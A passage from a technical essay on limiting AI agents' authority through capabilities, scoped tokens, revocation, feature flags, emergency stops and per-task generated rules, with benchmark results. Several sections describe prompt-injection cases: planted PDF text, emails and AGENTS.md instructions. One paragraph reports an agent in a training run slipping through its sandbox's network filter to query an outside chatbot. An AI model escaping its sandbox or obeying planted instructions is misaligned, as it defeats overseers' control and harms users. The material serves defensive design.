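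The powerbox applies the same principle to graphical programs. Miller and Shapiro list it among the patterns capability programmers use. An application starts with no access to the user's files. When the user clicks "Open", a trusted component shows the file dialog, and the application receives a capability for whichever file the user picks. Picking the file grants access to it, so the user makes the decision at run time without a separate security prompt. The application still cannot access any other files.

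The powerbox only partly fits an agent, because much of an agent's work is finding files the user didn't pick. It fits best for what the user does specify. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, treat the files the user selected, the destinations the user named and any explicit approvals as the upper limit on the agent's authority. In their example, a user asks for tables from two selected PDFs and a report in a named code repository. If hidden text in a PDF names a different repository, the checker blocks the call, because only the user's request may set the repository.

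### Capsicum

Few people use an operating system built entirely on capabilities. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added capabilities to FreeBSD, an existing Unix system. It builds on file descriptors, which already resemble capabilities because a program can't forge one but can pass one to another program. However, an ordinary descriptor carries too many rights. Even one opened only for reading lets its holder change the file's permission settings.

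Capsicum therefore wraps the descriptor in a capability with a list of permitted operations, chosen from about 60. A program can derive a new capability c′ from an existing one c, but only with a subset of its rights:

rights(c′) ⊆ rights(c)

The kernel checks these rights in the one function that turns a descriptor number into an open file. Every system call that takes a descriptor depends on this function, so the design largely meets Anderson's condition that nothing can bypass the check.

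Wrapping descriptors would achieve little if a program could still open files by name, so Capsicum adds capability mode, which a process enters with the cap_enter system call. In this mode, the kernel refuses access to every global namespace, including file paths, process IDs and network addresses. The process can't leave the mode, and all its child processes inherit it.

A process in capability mode can still open files inside a directory for which it holds a capability. In the paper's example, descriptor 4 is a capability for the directory /lib, which holds shared program libraries:

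| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `openat(4, "libc.so.7")` | Succeeds | The path starts at the granted directory and stays inside it |
| `openat(4, "../etc/passwd")` | Fails | The two dots lead up and out of the directory |
| `openat(4, "/etc/passwd")` | Fails | The path starts at the root of the whole file system |

Capsicum rejects any path that contains "..", even one that would end up back inside the directory the sandbox was granted. Watson and colleagues considered checking only whether a path climbs above that directory, but decided against it because two cooperating sandboxes could defeat the check by rearranging the directory tree during the lookup.

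Capsicum has two binding times. The ban on ambient access binds once, when the process enters capability mode, and no one can lift it for that process. The process can still gain particular rights while it runs, because a process outside the sandbox can send it further capabilities over a connection. In the modified version of gzip, a compression program, the part outside the sandbox opens each pair of files and passes the sandbox one capability for the input and one for the output. A constraint such as "the sandbox never reads the address book" is therefore bound only if every process that can send capabilities to the sandbox lacks access to the address book and cannot get it.

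The converted programs also show what programmers must do to bind constraints early. tcpdump, which captures and prints network traffic, needed only two new lines to enter capability mode after opening its input. But it could still read key presses from the user's terminal until the researchers restricted the terminal's descriptor too. It also could no longer look up host names, because the library for this opens a configuration file only at the first lookup, so the researchers sent lookups to a separate local service. The web browser Chromium needed about 100 lines, compared with 22,350 for its Windows sandbox, though its developers had already divided it into processes with different needs.

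### Confinement and revocation

Miller and colleagues reject two long-standing criticisms of capabilities and call them myths. The criticisms are that nobody can stop a program from passing its capabilities on and that nobody can take a capability back. In a 1988 thesis, Paul Karger wrote of "a fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem". In 2001, Chander, Dean and Mitchell described systems of unforgeable references in which "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible".

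Miller and Shapiro's reply on confinement depends on what a program needs to pass on a capability. Suppose a text editor wants to give a spell checker access to a draft. The editor must hold references to both the draft and the spell checker, because messages travel only along references. The transfer creates a direct link between the checker and the draft, but the two were already connected through the editor. No transfer can connect programs that had no path between them before. If a group of programs starts with no references to or from anything outside it, the group stays isolated whatever its members do. Whoever sets up the graph of references therefore binds the constraint at that moment. The argument covers communication that follows the system's rules, and Miller and Shapiro explicitly leave aside covert channels, such as signals hidden in timing.

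Earl Boebert raised an influential objection to capability systems in 1984. In his example, a secret-level program may read unclassified memory but not write to it. An unclassified program stores its own capability for writing in that memory. The secret-level program reads the capability and uses it to write secrets where anyone can see them. Miller and colleagues agree that this attack works if a capability is just a string of bits, which a program can copy like any other data. In most capability systems, however, the kernel or the programming language keeps capabilities separate from data, so permission to read data from memory doesn't include permission to take capabilities from it.

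Revocation uses a forwarder, which David Redell described in 1974. The editor creates a small program that relays requests to the draft, gives the spell checker a reference to this forwarder, and keeps a switch that cuts the link. If the checker has shared the forwarder with a grammar program, the switch cuts off both. Miller and colleagues concede that this doesn't literally revoke a capability, since the checker still holds its reference to the forwarder, but requests sent through it no longer reach the draft.

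Forwarders make auditing harder. Karger and Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of every program with permission to use a compromised object. Miller and Shapiro note that the list would omit the spell checker, which has permission only for the forwarder. An investigator would also have to know what the forwarder does.

A forwarder can also relay some requests and refuse others. For the old branches, the team could run a small program that holds the server login and offers the agent two operations, fetching work and adding commits. Because the agent would never hold the login, the team could cut off the agent's access without changing a password.

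### Tokens for a single call

A programmer adapting gzip knows that it needs one input and one output, but, as Zheng and colleagues note, an agent's needs vary with the task. Several designs from 2026 therefore grant access while the agent works, in small amounts and for short periods.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts a policy engine between the agent and its tools. The agent proposes a call and states its purpose. If the policy permits the call, the engine issues a signed token for one action on one resource, and a gateway checks the token before it forwards the call. In the banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must already hold a valid token for reading the balance, and the engine refuses a payment if the recipient's name comes only from untrusted text.

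These tokens are strings of bits, so Boebert's objection applies to them in principle. AgentCap compensates by binding each token to one agent and one session. The gateway rejects a token that a different agent presents, unless the holder has formally delegated it.

The researchers tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in an agent's banking, travel, chat and office tasks. Across 949 attacked cases, the attacks' success rate fell from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. On tasks without attacks, the agents' success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defense. The researchers also had the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote the policies. An administrator who can't foresee the requests won't have that advantage.

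### Handing access to a subagent

Many agents delegate parts of a task to subagents, which are further agents with their own instructions and conversation. Without special provision, a subagent may get everything its parent has. AgentCap permits a delegated token only if it meets five conditions, where a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls left, e the expiry time and d the number of times the token may be passed on again. The primed letters belong to the subagent's token:

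a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Because d shrinks at every step, every chain of delegation is finite. The gateway verifies the whole chain back to the original token at each use.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to sets. Each grant lists a purpose, kinds of data, operations and destinations, and a subagent's grant may contain only items from its parent's grant. In one example, an agent that summarizes a confidential contract asks a subagent to format the text. The subagent's grant lets it transform the text and send it to the user. If planted text causes the parent to add an outside web address, the monitor does not create the grant, because the parent's own grant doesn't include that address.

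Not all current products follow this rule. In the coding agent OpenCode, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), subagents inherit only the parent's deny rules. If a parent was never granted some access but no rule denies it, the parent may therefore start a subagent that has it.

Bouras and colleagues measured how much it helps to give each agent its own permissions. Their system, CapScope, asks a model which files and commands a task will need, based only on the user's request and the names of the project's files. The harness freezes the answer as a ceiling before any agent reads the files' contents. In the experiment, one agent coordinated the repair of a small Python program, a second ran the tests, a third edited the code and a fourth checked the result. The researchers planted an instruction for an unneeded action in one of five places, such as the test output or a comment in the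 code. They ran five repair tasks three times for each place, under four arrangements:

| Permissions | Planted action ran | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One general deny list for all agents | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One task-specific policy for all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| Separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

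The general deny list hardly helped because the planted actions were ordinary project work, which no such list would mention. A policy shared across the task has to permit source code edits because the repair needs them, so the agent that reads the poisoned test output is also allowed to make them. With separate permissions, that agent could run tests but not edit code.

The three planted actions that still ran all came from AGENTS.md, an instruction file that the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues attribute such cases to grants wider than the subtask needed, or to planted text that influenced which access the coordinating agent requested for a subagent. Narrowing can't correct a bad choice that stays below the ceiling. Agents that kept retrying refused actions caused some of the extra time, and five runs reached the 900-second limit. The experiment used only five small repairs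 and one model, so it provides little evidence about large projects, where the initial guess at the necessary files would probably be wrong more often.

CapScope's designers acknowledge that it is not a capability system in Hardy's sense. The model refers to files by name, and the harness looks up each name in a table for that agent. An agent with permission to edit a folder can therefore still confuse a file the user meant with one an attacker named, if both are in the folder.

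### Taking access back during a task

A subagent's access may also outlast its purpose. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes a monitor called PORTICO that grants access for one subgoal and then withdraws it. In the main example, a coding agent has to carry a timeout setting from one file into another:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
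2. It asks for the second file. The task's written contract provides for this, so the monitor issues temporary handles for reading and writing it.
3. The agent makes the change and the tests pass.
4. The monitor withdraws the handles. If the agent tries to use one again, the monitor rejects the call.

Only trusted events, such as a test run that the monitor started, can start or prevent step 4. The model's statement that it has finished or still needs the file has no effect. The file's name remains in the conversation but no longer gives access by itself.

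Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same handles at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the tasks equally well. PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse a handle after its subgoal had ended, while the other version permitted all 10. This confirms that the mechanism works, but the attempts were part of controlled tests, so they don't measure how often agents misuse old access in ordinary work.

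Withdrawal also has to reach subagents, because a subagent may sit in a queue and start after the user has canceled the task. In DelegateGuard, revoking a grant revokes every grant derived from it. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five cases in which a subagent tried to send data after its parent's task had ended. A fixed list of permitted destinations allowed all five attempts because the destinations were still on it, while DelegateGuard blocked them all.

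### Misuse of access the agent already has

Capabilities prevent a confused deputy when the attacker has to supply the reference, but not when the deputy already holds it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) prove this for a small programming language in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. In one of their examples, a trusted program copies a value from a place an attacker can write to into a protected one, so the attacker decides what ends up there without ever naming the protected place. They also identify conditions under which capabilities stop every such attack, but these essentially forbid trusted programs from holding references to anything worth protecting. Their alternative is to track which parties influenced each value. CaMeL applies this approach to agents by tagging data with its origin.

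DelegateGuard has the same limit for outgoing data. If an agent may post review comments on a public website, a monitor that checks the sender, purpose, kind of data and destination, but not the text, cannot distinguish a harmless comment from one that contains a secret, so it permits both. In a test with 45 attacked workflows, 9 still leaked data, all through such public comments. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend also checking the content sent to destinations that outsiders can see. The initial grant matters even more. When the researchers added a single outside web address to it for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked as before.

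A general shell is the hardest kind of access to constrain in coding agents. Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions, the things it can use directly, from its authority, which includes everything it can bring about through other programs. A subagent may have permission to run only the test command, but the tests load the project's own code, which can do whatever the account allows. Bouras and colleagues note this gap in CapScope. They also note that its read limits apply to the dedicated file-reading tool, while common search commands in the shell can look outside the permitted folder.

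PORTICO tries to work out which files, network hosts and other resources each shell command would affect. If it can't classify a command, it either refuses the command or requires explicit approval. PORTICO therefore still has to judge a command by its text, which is difficult. If the agent may run tidy.sh in a shell that has the team's server login, its handle for running scripts lets it delete the branches, even if the handle expires quickly.

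The remedy is to narrow the tool before giving the agent a handle for it. A sandbox or a mechanism like Capsicum can limit the shell process itself. If the work is predictable, developers can replace the shell with a tool that runs only the project's tests, in a process with no network connection and no login.

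## Feature flags: changing a constraint on running agents

A feature flag is a switch that running software reads to choose between two behaviors, so whoever controls the switch can change the behavior without releasing new software. Suppose a company has 400 agents running on different machines and learns that one of their tools sometimes deletes the wrong branches. Editing the settings on every machine may take hours. If every harness reads a flag before it runs the tool, one person can disable the tool everywhere by changing the flag.

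### How a harness evaluates a flag

Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, separates the toggle point, where the program takes one path or the other, from the toggle router, which works out whether the flag is on. In a harness, the toggle point belongs in the permission check. For writing to the team's server, it could look like this:

```js
if (!flags.isOn("allow-server-writes", { user, team }, false)) {
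  return deny("Writing to the shared server is switched off.");
}
```

The router then works roughly as follows:

1. It looks up the flag's configuration, usually in a local copy that the program refreshes from a central flag service.
2. It compares the user and team with the flag's rules, such as "on for the infrastructure team".
3. It returns the value from the matching rule, or the flag's general value if no rule matches.
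4. If it has no configuration at all, for example because the flag service was unreachable at startup, it returns the default in the call, here `false`.

Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues found 14 kinds of rule for turning a flag on, mostly in the documentation of 20 open-source flag systems. A rule can select named users, groups, network addresses, a period of time or a percentage of users. For a percentage, the router can use the remainder of the user's ID after division by 100:

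on if ID mod 100 < p

With p = 1, the flag is on for about 1% of users, and those users get the same result at every check. Raising p to 10 adds users without dropping the first group.

The default in step 4 needs more care for a safety constraint than for a new button. Hodgson recommends that "off" mean the existing behavior and "on" the new one. A team that follows this convention when adding a stricter rule might call the flag "block-server-writes", and "off" would lift the restriction. In Hodgson's simplest router, a flag missing from the configuration also counts as off, so a misspelled name would let the agent write to the server. If the flag is named after the permission, as in the example, a misspelled name keeps the agent restricted until somebody corrects it.

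If the flag service goes down later, the problem is less visible because the harness still has its local copy and may continue with old values for hours. The harness's developers can set a maximum age for the copy, after which the harness refuses the calls that the flag controls. This protects the constraint, but an outage then also interrupts the agents' work.

### Lifetime and rate of change

Hodgson classifies flags by how long they exist and how dynamic their decisions are. The last column applies the four kinds to agents.

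| Kind | Lifetime | How the decision changes | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Usually a week or two | With a new release | Hide an unfinished deletion tool |
| Experiment | Hours or weeks | From user to user | Compare two wordings of an approval question |
| Ops | Mostly short, but a few emergency switches stay for good | When an operator changes it | Withdraw a faulty tool |
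| Permissioning | Up to several years | From user to user | Let only the infrastructure team's agents write to the server |

Feature flags can be dynamic in two ways. An operator may change an ops flag at any moment. A permissioning flag returns different results for different users, but its rules may stay the same for months, and changing them may require a new deployment. An administrator can therefore fix a constraint early even though its result varies with each request.

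Flags usually get their values late. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues found that run time was the most common binding time in the documentation they examined, and they found no flag bound at build time. Seven of the eight publications on flags that they analyzed also name run time.

A flag that can lift a constraint leaves it unbound for everyone who can change the flag, which may be many people. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues describe the practice of giving testers, salespeople and product managers access to flags so that developers don't become a bottleneck. This is convenient for launching a feature, but a company would probably want fewer people to control what its agents may delete.

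One safe arrangement is to let flags only remove calls from the set that the deployment configuration permits. An operator can then disable a call and re-enable it later, but no flag can lift a constraint bound at deployment.

The agent must also be unable to set the flag. Some systems let a tester override a flag for one request through a cookie or a header, and Hodgson warns that curious or malicious users may do the same. An agent that writes its own web requests or environment variables could also override a flag. The harness should therefore read safety flags only from a source the agent can't write to, or accept only overrides with a valid cryptographic signature.

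Hodgson prefers to keep flag settings in source control and change them through a new deployment wherever the flag allows it. The change then goes through the same tests as a code change, and anyone can look up the flag's state in an earlier release. For agents, this is a good reason to keep permanent prohibitions in the deployment configuration and reserve fast flags for constraints that may have to change within minutes.

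### Staged rollouts, withdrawals and emergency stops

A stricter rule can break legitimate work, as the losses in Boundary-Bench show. With a flag, a team can introduce the rule gradually. The team might first block pushes to the shared server for its own staff, then for 1% of users chosen at random, and extend the rule if few useful calls fail. Hodgson calls the random-sample stage a canary release. The team should assign each session or user to one group, since an agent whose permissions changed between calls would be hard to debug.

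When a new rule addresses a real danger, a gradual rollout leaves some users exposed to that danger for longer. At 1%, the other 99% of users still have agents running under the old rule. A team that already knows a tool is destructive should withdraw it for everybody and investigate afterwards.

To withdraw a tool, the harness removes it from the model's input and refuses any call the model has already proposed. If the agent's shell keeps the server login, the agent can still run a script such as tidy.sh, so the team may also have to revoke the login.

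An emergency stop ends all activity of an agent or a group of agents. It is more drastic than the long-lived "kill switches" Hodgson describes because it may leave a job half done, with a database partly converted or only some of the branches deleted. In one of Hodgson's examples, an online retailer used kill switches to turn off non-critical parts of its site before a popular product went on sale, so that the purchasing process could cope with the load.

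### From the switch to the agent

Changing a flag doesn't immediately change what an agent does. The total delay has up to four parts:

delay ≤ d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄

Here d₁ is the time until the new value reaches the harness, d₂ is how long the harness keeps using a cached answer, d₃ is the time between the last permission check and the start of a call, and d₄ is the time a running call still needs to finish.

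Suppose a harness fetches new flag values every 30 seconds and caches each answer for another 10. An agent proposes a batch of two calls, a five-minute test run and a command that deletes old branches. The harness, like Agentao, checks the whole batch before it runs the first call. If an operator turns off server writes one minute into the test run, the new value takes effect within 40 seconds, before the deletion starts. But the harness has already approved the deletion and doesn't check again, so it deletes the branches four minutes after the operator withdrew permission.

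A second check immediately before each call removes most of d₃. A call that waits for a person's answer also needs this check after the answer arrives, since the operator may change the flag while the question is on the screen. A standing approval, such as "don't ask again", is also a cached answer, so the harness should check the flag before using it.

To shorten d₄, the harness has to end the running command and every process the command started. This can't undo what the command has already done. If the script has already deleted six of ten branches, the emergency stop saves at most four, and possibly fewer if the server has already accepted more delete requests.

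OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, 2026, gives a figure for part of this delay. It describes a central system, which the company calls Control Room, that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research workload that runs a model, including agents in training and evaluation, and was built to keep working when other systems fail.

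The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. When the job next requests model output, the inference engine, which runs the model, checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The maximum of 35 seconds comes from a cache in this permission check, so it corresponds to d₂, and OpenAI is working to reduce it. If Control Room fails, or someone shuts it down or tampers with it, the engine rejects requests by default until the service is back. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while customer services have separate emergency procedures.

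Refusing model output prevents an agent from proposing further calls, but it doesn't by itself end a shell command that the harness has already started. An agent might therefore still cause effects after the 35 seconds.

The count also starts only when a person or system decides to stop the job. An incident on September 20, 2026 shows how long the earlier steps can take. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) reports that an agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in its sandbox's network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A faster switch would have shortened only the last step. According to 日本時事新聞's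 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI's research jobs now stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

### Three outages

Flags and emergency switches are software, and their failures can do more damage than the behavior they were meant to control. The following three cases did not involve AI agents, but a harness with flags has the same weak points.

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the US stock market. According to an October 2013 Securities and Exchange Commission order, Knight had written new code for its order router and reused a flag that once activated Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers. When the flag went on, those seven ran the new function and the eighth ran Power Peg. Power Peg kept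 sending orders because a change in 2005 had disconnected the code that checked whether an order was complete.

In 45 minutes, the router made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million. Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers. The flag was still on, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

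Hodgson uses the loss as a warning about badly managed flags. The remedy is to delete a flag together with the code behind it, and never to give an old flag a new meaning. If a harness reuses "allow-server-writes" for a harmless purpose, turning the flag on could allow server writes again on every machine that still runs the old version. Some teams schedule a flag's removal when they create it, or give it an expiry date after which a test fails or the program refuses to start. The expiry of a safety flag must not simply lift the constraint.

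Teams often postpone removing flags. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues summarize a study of 12 Python projects in which developers removed 75% of flags within 49 weeks. That is long compared with the week or two that Hodgson suggests for a release flag. At Uber, an automated tool proposed deleting the code for 1,381 unused flags over a year and a half, and developers accepted 65% of the proposals unchanged.

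Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025 began in Service Control, the system that checks whether a request to a Google service is authorized and within its quota. According to Google's incident report, engineers had added a new quota check on May 29 and released it region by region. The fault didn't show up during the release because no policy yet used the new code. On June 12, someone added a policy with blank fields, and Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed in region after region.

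The new check had an emergency switch but no feature flag for turning it on gradually. Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25 and finished applying it after about 40. The largest affected region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because its restarting servers overloaded the database they depended on. Google concluded that a flag would have exposed the fault in testing. A staged release of an agent harness therefore isn't enough if a new rule can then reach all agents at once. The harness also needs a defined response to a rule it can't read.

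After their outages, Google and Cloudflare planned to let more traffic through when a check fails, because faulty checks had cut off huge numbers of ordinary users. OpenAI's Control Room instead refuses requests when it fails. This makes sense for research agents, because an interrupted research job usually does less harm than an uncontrolled one. A harness can also handle each kind of call differently. During an outage of the flag service, it could let the agent read project files but refuse anything that changes the shared server.

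The December 5, 2025 outage at Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for many websites, started when engineers used an emergency switch. While protecting customers from a newly discovered weakness in a popular web framework, they found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they turned the tool off. They used a configuration system that reaches all servers within seconds, without a gradual rollout.

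According to Cloudflare, nobody had applied the switch to a rule of this type before. The older version of its server software skipped the rule correctly, but code that ran afterward tried to use the rule's result and crashed because there was none. The error had been in the code for years. The failure affected about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles and lasted around 25 minutes.

The off position therefore needs testing as much as the on position. Ten on-off flags have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but Hodgson considers testing them all unnecessary because most flags don't interact. Teams should test the settings they expect to use and the fallback with the new flags off. To test an emergency stop, they should stop a real agent in the middle of a tool call in a test environment and check that its processes have ended. Stan reports that an executive order issued by California's governor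 on September 18, 2026 similarly directs state officials to advance an emergency switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

### When the vendor changes the default

A product's default setting works much like a flag that the vendor controls. In Claude Code, Anthropic's default permission mode applies unless user, project or organization settings specify a different one.

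On August 14, 2026, Anthropic changed that default for new sessions on several plans from human approval to auto mode. If a developer on the Team plan had no mode set in any settings file, Claude Code would have needed the developer's approval to delete branches on the server in a session on August 13. In a new session a day later, the reviewing model would have decided whether to allow the deletion, although nobody on the team had edited a file.

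The effect depended on what people had already set:

| Situation before the change | Effect |
|---|---|
| No default chosen, on an affected plan | A notice in the product, and new sessions start in auto mode |
| A different default chosen by the user | Possibly a one-time question about switching |
| A default in the organization's managed settings | No change |
| Enterprise plan or access through the API or a cloud provider | Auto mode stays optional for the time being |

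On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It planned to extend the change to Enterprise plans later, giving administrators more time to review it, and would email them before their organizations' default changed.

The change left administrators' deny rules in force, but it did affect some permissions. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. The rules remain in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. A team that reads only its own settings files could therefore misjudge what its agents may do without review.

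Pinning means setting a value explicitly so that a new vendor default doesn't replace it. An administrator can pin the starting mode for an organization with `defaultMode` in the managed settings. The starting mode then changes when the organization deploys new settings, rather than when Anthropic releases a new default. The user can still switch modes during a session with a key combination or a menu.

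Another managed setting, `disableAutoMode`, removes auto mode, so users who can't edit managed settings can't hand these decisions to the reviewing model. Pinning this setting binds the choice of who decides, but if the organization uses Manual mode, the constraint on branch deletion still depends on the user's answer when the question appears. Only a deny rule or a login with narrower permissions can settle the deletion in advance.

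A personal default gives weaker protection than a managed one. A user in the middle of other work may agree when Anthropic asks about switching, and that changes the setting for later sessions too. An organization that wants to make this choice once for everybody has to put it in the managed settings.

An organization that pins a mode also stops receiving improvements to the default automatically. Anthropic justified the change with tests in which auto mode caught more dangerous commands than people did, so pinning to human approval isn't necessarily stricter. A pinned mode, like any long-lived flag, should have an owner and a review date, and the owner should compare it with the current default when the vendor changes the reviewing model or the rules around it.

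## Rules generated for one task

Deployment settings and flags have to suit every task an agent may receive, so they are often too loose for some tasks and too strict for others. In several research designs, a language model instead turns each user request into explicit rules about tools and their arguments when the task arrives, and ordinary code checks every call against those rules until the task ends. If nobody can add permissions during the task, the constraint binds at its start, after the harness has loaded its settings and before the agent proposes its first call.

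Writing the rules before the agent starts work helps protect them from prompt injection. The model that writes them receives the request, but none of the files, web pages or messages that the agent will read later. Text planted in one of those may still lead the acting model to propose a harmful call, but it can't change the rule that blocks the call, because that rule has already been written.

### A rule set for the old branches

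Suppose a user writes, "Delete my local branches that are already merged, and leave the server alone." The agent has separate tools for listing branches, deleting a branch and running shell commands. In the rule language that Shi, He and colleagues (2025) define in *Progent*, slightly simplified, a model could turn the request into this:

```
allow  list_branches  when { where in ["local", "server"] }
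allow  delete_branch  when { where == "local" and not (name == "main") }
forbid delete_branch  when { where == "server" }
forbid run_shell      when { true }
```

Progent checks the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. The two forbid rules are therefore redundant for now, but as long as they remain, no later allow rule can give the agent access to the server or the shell. Without the last line, a later allow rule could let the agent delete server branches through a script like tidy.sh. A rule can also specify whether, after a refusal, the harness ends the run, asks the user, or sends the model an error message so that it tries something else.

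The rules still permit more than the request calls for, because the model doesn't yet have a list of merged branches. Until the agent lists them, the second rule allows it to delete any local branch except main.

### What the rule writer may read

Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) present in *Contextual Agent Security*, is one of the simpler designs:

1. A developer decides in advance which information to trust, such as the user's name and the names of the user's files.
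2. When a request arrives, a model receives it together with this information, the tools' documentation and some example policies.
3. For each tool function, the model writes down whether it may run at all, a condition on its arguments, and a reason in plain language.
4. Code checks each proposed call against the conditions. If it refuses one, it returns the reason to the agent, which may try another call.

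In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The generated policy lets it send mail only from Alice, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids deleting mail. The stated reason for the recipient rule is that the recipient must be on Alice's list of work contacts, but the condition tests only the address's domain. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to check that reasons and conditions match.

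Giving the rule writer more trusted information leads to tighter rules, but it also gives an attacker more ways to reach the rule writer. If the model writing the rules knows the team's email addresses, it can name one recipient instead of a whole domain, but an email address can be long enough to hold an instruction. So can a branch name, and anyone who can push to the server may choose one, so a developer shouldn't treat the list of branches as trusted. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) also keeps descriptions supplied by outside tool providers away from the rule writer, which sees only the request and tool definitions that the host has reviewed.

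Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the agent's model. Averaged over five trials, the agent completed 14.0 tasks without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under one that forbade every change. They also planted an email with instructions to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails". They planted only one email, so the test doesn't give an attack success rate, and the model is now old.

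Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has a setting, `security.enableConseca`, that uses a model to generate tool policies from the user's prompt and enforce them. It is off by default.

### Adding permissions during a task

An agent sometimes learns which tools a task requires only after starting it. In Progent's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rule set permits only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, which requires three more tools. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent receives both the useful request and the harmful one as text in tool results.

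Progent handles this by letting a model propose new rules and comparing them with the old ones. Let A(P) be the set of calls that rule set P allows. A proposed set P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and otherwise an expansion, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, makes the comparison, so a persuasive email has no influence on the result. Narrowings take effect automatically. Expansions wait for an approver, which can be a person, a list of tools to approve without asking, or a setting that accepts or refuses everything.

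Suppose the agent lists the merged branches and finds fix-login and test-2. A new rule that permits deleting only those two narrows the agent's permissions, so it applies at once. A rule that permits deletions on the server expands them. The server constraint is therefore bound at the start of the task only if Progent refuses all expansions.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent lowered the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench, another set of attacked tasks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools.

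In these runs, Progent accepted every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% rate therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules, not the guarantee about expansions. The rate was 2.5% when the initial rules were frozen, and zero when a security-conscious person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the person would have had few expansions to review.

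ToolFence adds permissions one at a time. If the agent proposes a call that no rule covers, a separate model judges whether the request justifies the call. If so, the harness adds a rule for exactly that call, and the agent has to propose it again. ToolFence also keeps the form of each approved rule, without its values, for later sessions, which halves the number of these judgments.

### Where an argument came from

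A rule that permits a payment tool doesn't protect the user if an attacker can choose the recipient. In one of ToolFence's examples, the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the company named in a particular bill, but a planted message gives a different account number. The tool and the amount are right, so the theft differs from the intended payment only in where the account number came from.

ToolFence gives each argument one of three bindings. A sensitive argument must equal a value in the user's request or in a trusted record. A derived argument must appear in a named field of a named tool's output from the current session. A free argument may take any value. Each rule also has a budget, so a permission for one payment doesn't cover a second. If the task is to delete merged local branches, for example, the rule could require every name passed to the deletion tool to come from the list of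 those branches.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, goes further and fixes the whole program before running it. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts information from untrusted text. A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its origin and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against policies written in advance. In the branch example, the program might list the merged local branches and delete each one in a loop. If a branch name contains an instruction, the interpreter treats the name as text, so the instruction can't add another call.

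Anyone reviewing such a program before it runs needs it to be written in a language that is easy to analyze. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes the choice of Python because features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to tell how information will flow. It recommends a smaller language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

### When a rule is missing

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), is a language for rules with a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. A rule for the branches could read:

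```
rule @server_deletion
trigger delete_branch
check !is_local_branch
enforce user_inspection
end
```

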